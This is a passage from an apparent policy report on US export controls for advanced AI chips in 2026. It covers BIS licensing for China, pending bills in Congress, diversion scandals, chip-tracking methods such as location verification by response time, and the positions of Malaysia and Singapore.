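The United States has also loosened its rules for China, at least on paper. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed some chip exports to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, is just below the TPP limit, and Nvidia's B200 is far above it.

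The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- the United States has enough of the product that no American customer's order will be delayed;
- making chips for China won't take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will check its own customers and block unauthorised remote use;
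- an independent American laboratory will test samples in the United States before export.

The 50% limit applies to each product separately. If American customers have received a million H200s, at most 500,000 can go to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. To ship them all, the two companies would need to have supplied at least 1.76 million of the same products to American customers.

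These certifications protect only customers in the United States. A Polish company that wants H200s gets no priority over a Chinese one, although Poland is an ally and CNAS argues for rationing on behalf of allies too. If most of the 880,000 approved chips are H200s, they would have more computing power than all seven planned EU gigafactories at their minimum full size.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and by late November Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s to China, so the opening lasted less than a year. Tang and Tran also find the policy ambiguous and hard to enforce. It is inconsistent too, because BIS may approve H200s for a Chinese company's data centre in China but presumes denial if the same company wants them for one abroad.

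### Bills in Congress

Congress now appears likely to put tighter restrictions into law. According to Eastland, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The final text was not yet public, and both houses still had to vote.

| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
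|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern; restricts Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to check the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Restricts more chip-making equipment for China, after talks with allies | Cleared for the defence bill |
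| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS require licences for remote use of controlled chips | Through the House, not the Senate |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information | Through the Senate, awaiting the House |

Accounts of the AI Overwatch Act differ because lawmakers have circulated several versions. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated text with a permanent ban. The version introduced in the House would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

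The Chip Security Act would affect friendly countries most directly, because it covers advanced chips sent to any foreign country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the act would make chip companies share credible information about diversion and direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year to introduce the required checks on chips, which can be software, hardware or physical checks, as the department chooses. If the final law keeps that deadline, a Polish or Indian buyer could need approved checks for new chips by the end of 2027.

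The Remote Access Security Act matters because of the legal doubts about the November 2026 rule. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House passed it on 12 January 2026. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, although the remote-access part of the AI Overwatch Act may have some of the same effects.

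The November elections are unlikely to reverse this trend. Democrats will control both houses from January, and their leader in the House, like the outgoing Republican speaker, supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. The bills would make the restrictions on China more durable, because BIS has made major changes to its chip rules at least four times since January 2025, while undoing a statute takes another act of Congress. As reported so far, none of the bills gives a friendly country a lasting right to buy chips.

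The administration is less united than Congress. BIS took the unusual step of stating that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release, and WilmerHale sees signs of a split in that statement. A foreign government that has spent years building trust with BIS may find that another part of the US government decides its terms.

### Why the November rule came when it did

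The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company and major Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips. Lau and colleagues, citing New York Times investigations, write that Commerce Department agents spent months on the case before the Justice Department took it over in late 2025. Members of Congress accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly, but it said it had followed proper procedure. The allegations became a major public issue at the end of October 2026. BIS released the rule in mid-November and put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November.

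Companies had expected a rule on remote access for some time, so the scandal explains its timing better than its content. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS issued the rule amid worldwide attention to diversion and predictions of intense oversight by Congress. One company's alleged conduct can thus speed up restrictions on a whole country, including uninvolved buyers.

### What each check can find

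BIS and chip sellers use several kinds of check, and no single one shows both where a chip is and who is using it.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Who rents the chips and who owns the customer | False ownership records; use spread across several providers |
| Monthly shipment reports | Which chips an exporter sent to American-owned companies in the five countries | Anything that happens after delivery |
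| On-site inspections | Whether the listed chips are in the building that day | Movements between visits; remote users |
| Location verification | Whether a chip that replies is within a certain distance | The exact building; remote users; chips that don't reply |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Small ones |

Customer checks address the November rule most directly, because the rule depends on who uses the chips. Billing records can help with these checks, since they already show how many chips each customer of a cloud company has used and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes this as possible today. But each company sees only its own customers, and identity checks across several companies would need more coordination, so Ansari classes those as a near-term possibility.

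The monthly reports give investigators a starting list. If an exporter reports 1,000 B300s at a site in Johor, an inspector can later compare their serial numbers with the report. For local operators, licence applications could serve the same purpose.

An inspector doesn't have to check every chip. Suppose 200 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing and an inspector asks to see 150, chosen at random. The chance that none of the 150 is missing is:

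chance of finding nothing wrong = 0.98^150 ≈ 5%

The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding a problem. If only 20 chips were missing, the chance would drop to about 26%. Sampling is much better at finding large losses than small ones, and it works only if the site can't prepare for the visit. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes this point about the Chip Security Act, whose committee text allows "periodic" audits without requiring random or short-notice ones.

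Satellites cannot replace a host's cooperation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The November rule's threshold is only 758 H100s, so a data centre could exceed it more than tenfold and still be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

### How response times show where a chip is

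Location verification uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a random number to a chip, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the response time limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = 200 × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

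Suppose a server in Singapore receives a reply in two milliseconds from a chip that should be in Johor. If the signal travelled through fibre, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, because some radio links are faster than fibre, and get a limit of 300 kilometres. Both limits rule out China. Even the island province of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds through fibre.

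The same reply doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, since Singapore itself and the Indonesian island of Batam are also within 200 kilometres. Moving a chip between these countries can require a US licence. More servers in different places would narrow the area, but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Only a narrow strait separates Johor from Singapore, so that isn't accurate enough to tell which country a chip near the border is in.

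A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one. A chip that takes 25 milliseconds to answer could be in China, or in Johor behind a congested network. An inspector would have to repeat the test or visit the site. The method also works only if nobody has extracted the chip's secret key, since anyone who had the key could answer from another place.

Nvidia has begun to make a system of this kind compulsory for some customers. On 30 November, it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the system assesses location from server data and communication delays.

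The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten put that at about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, a total that includes other companies' chips. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the software requirement either.

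### Industry's objection and buyers' fear of a shut-off

American chip companies have opposed mandatory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment.

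The objection is weak against simple location checks, because Nvidia is now requiring them of some customers, but much stronger against new on-chip features that measure or limit use. Ansari finds no working prototypes of tamper-resistant metering. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years before enough chips had it. A law requiring such features in 2027 could delay shipments, and small buyers would probably suffer most because they already wait longest.

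Buyers, by contrast, worry that chips they own could stop working. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip has thousands of tiny security circuits and an allowance that decreases as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new authorisation. If the authorisations stopped, a government could lose the use of its own chips within weeks. Ownership would then give little protection against a cut-off, though that protection is the main argument for it.

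This fear has already affected Nvidia's business. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Friendly governments also have reason to ask whether the chips have back doors. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed plans for enforcing international AI agreements, four of which include kill switches. Those plans concern possible treaties rather than current export rules, but a government that expects to use a chip for five years also has to consider what a later law might require.

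Fleet Intelligence is less intrusive than that. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the tool's open-source program collects server data but cannot change anything, and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers can inspect the program on their own servers, but not necessarily everything that happens in Nvidia's cloud. That could be a problem for the planned EU gigafactories, whose tender requires that certain foreign authorities be unable to access operational data.

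A buyer can ask for terms that let the United States track chips without gaining control over them, such as the power to switch off a hospital's servers. For instance, the contract could require that chips keep working if the tracking service fails, that the seller collect only the data needed for location checks, and that a missed reply lead to an inspection rather than a shut-off. Ansari supports a similar principle for hardware checks, arguing that they should reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because tamper-proof chips are unrealistic.

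### What Malaysia and Singapore have offered

Malaysia used to leave data centres alone but now helps enforce American rules. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, for the export and transit of American high-performance AI chips. Since the November 2026 rule, it has also asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's buyers.

The permit covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. It barely covers chips that stay in Johor and serve customers in China, which are the main focus of the November rule. The disclosure law that Malaysia is drafting would bring the government closer to addressing that problem, especially if operators also had to name their largest customers.

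Singapore has relied more on investigations and diplomacy. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled a server supplier about who would ultimately receive its equipment. The authorities are also investigating Megaspeed. Singapore was still subject to the licence requirement despite these cases and its place in Pax Silica.

Neither country can easily tell what else it should do. Washington hasn't publicly explained why it chose each of the four Southeast Asian countries, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*. Liu Han-Wei, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told CNA that the rule puts the legal duties on companies but also raises expectations of their governments. Without published criteria, Malaysia could pass its disclosure law and still not know whether it had met those expectations.

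Enforcing another country's rules also hurts Malaysia's government politically at home, and Chinese customers may leave. The government could defend enforcement more easily if Washington promised something specific in return, such as a decision within 60 days for any operator that uses location checks and has no restricted customers.

### What licence decisions in 2027 could show

The first evidence will come early in 2027. Data centres that already served restricted companies need licences by 17 February, and G42's approval expires on 6 April unless BIS extends it. The February decisions will show how BIS treats operators with Chinese customers. Applications from local companies without such customers, such as Singtel in Singapore, would be a better test of whether BIS rewards compliance.

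Local operators would have good reason to accept location checks if licensing data showed that those with the checks and complete customer records usually received a licence within two months, while those with poor records waited six months or were refused. If both groups waited equally long, the checks would only add costs.

Comparing Malaysia with Thailand, whose export-control system is still incomplete, could show whether governments' efforts also affect American licensing decisions. If Malaysia passes its disclosure law and its companies then get faster decisions than similar Thai companies, that would suggest the United States rewards better enforcement. The comparison would need to exclude the exempt American operators and account for any trade or defence deal signed in the meantime.

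Removing a country from the list would be even stronger evidence, particularly if BIS explained what that country had done. If BIS instead added conditions after a country had tightened its controls and bought its chips, other importers would have less reason to cooperate.

Even if American terms are working well in 2027, only one administration will have kept them. A five-year plan that begins that year runs past January 2029, when a new president takes office. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted only four months after the administration that issued it left office, so importers should give more weight to terms that a second administration keeps.
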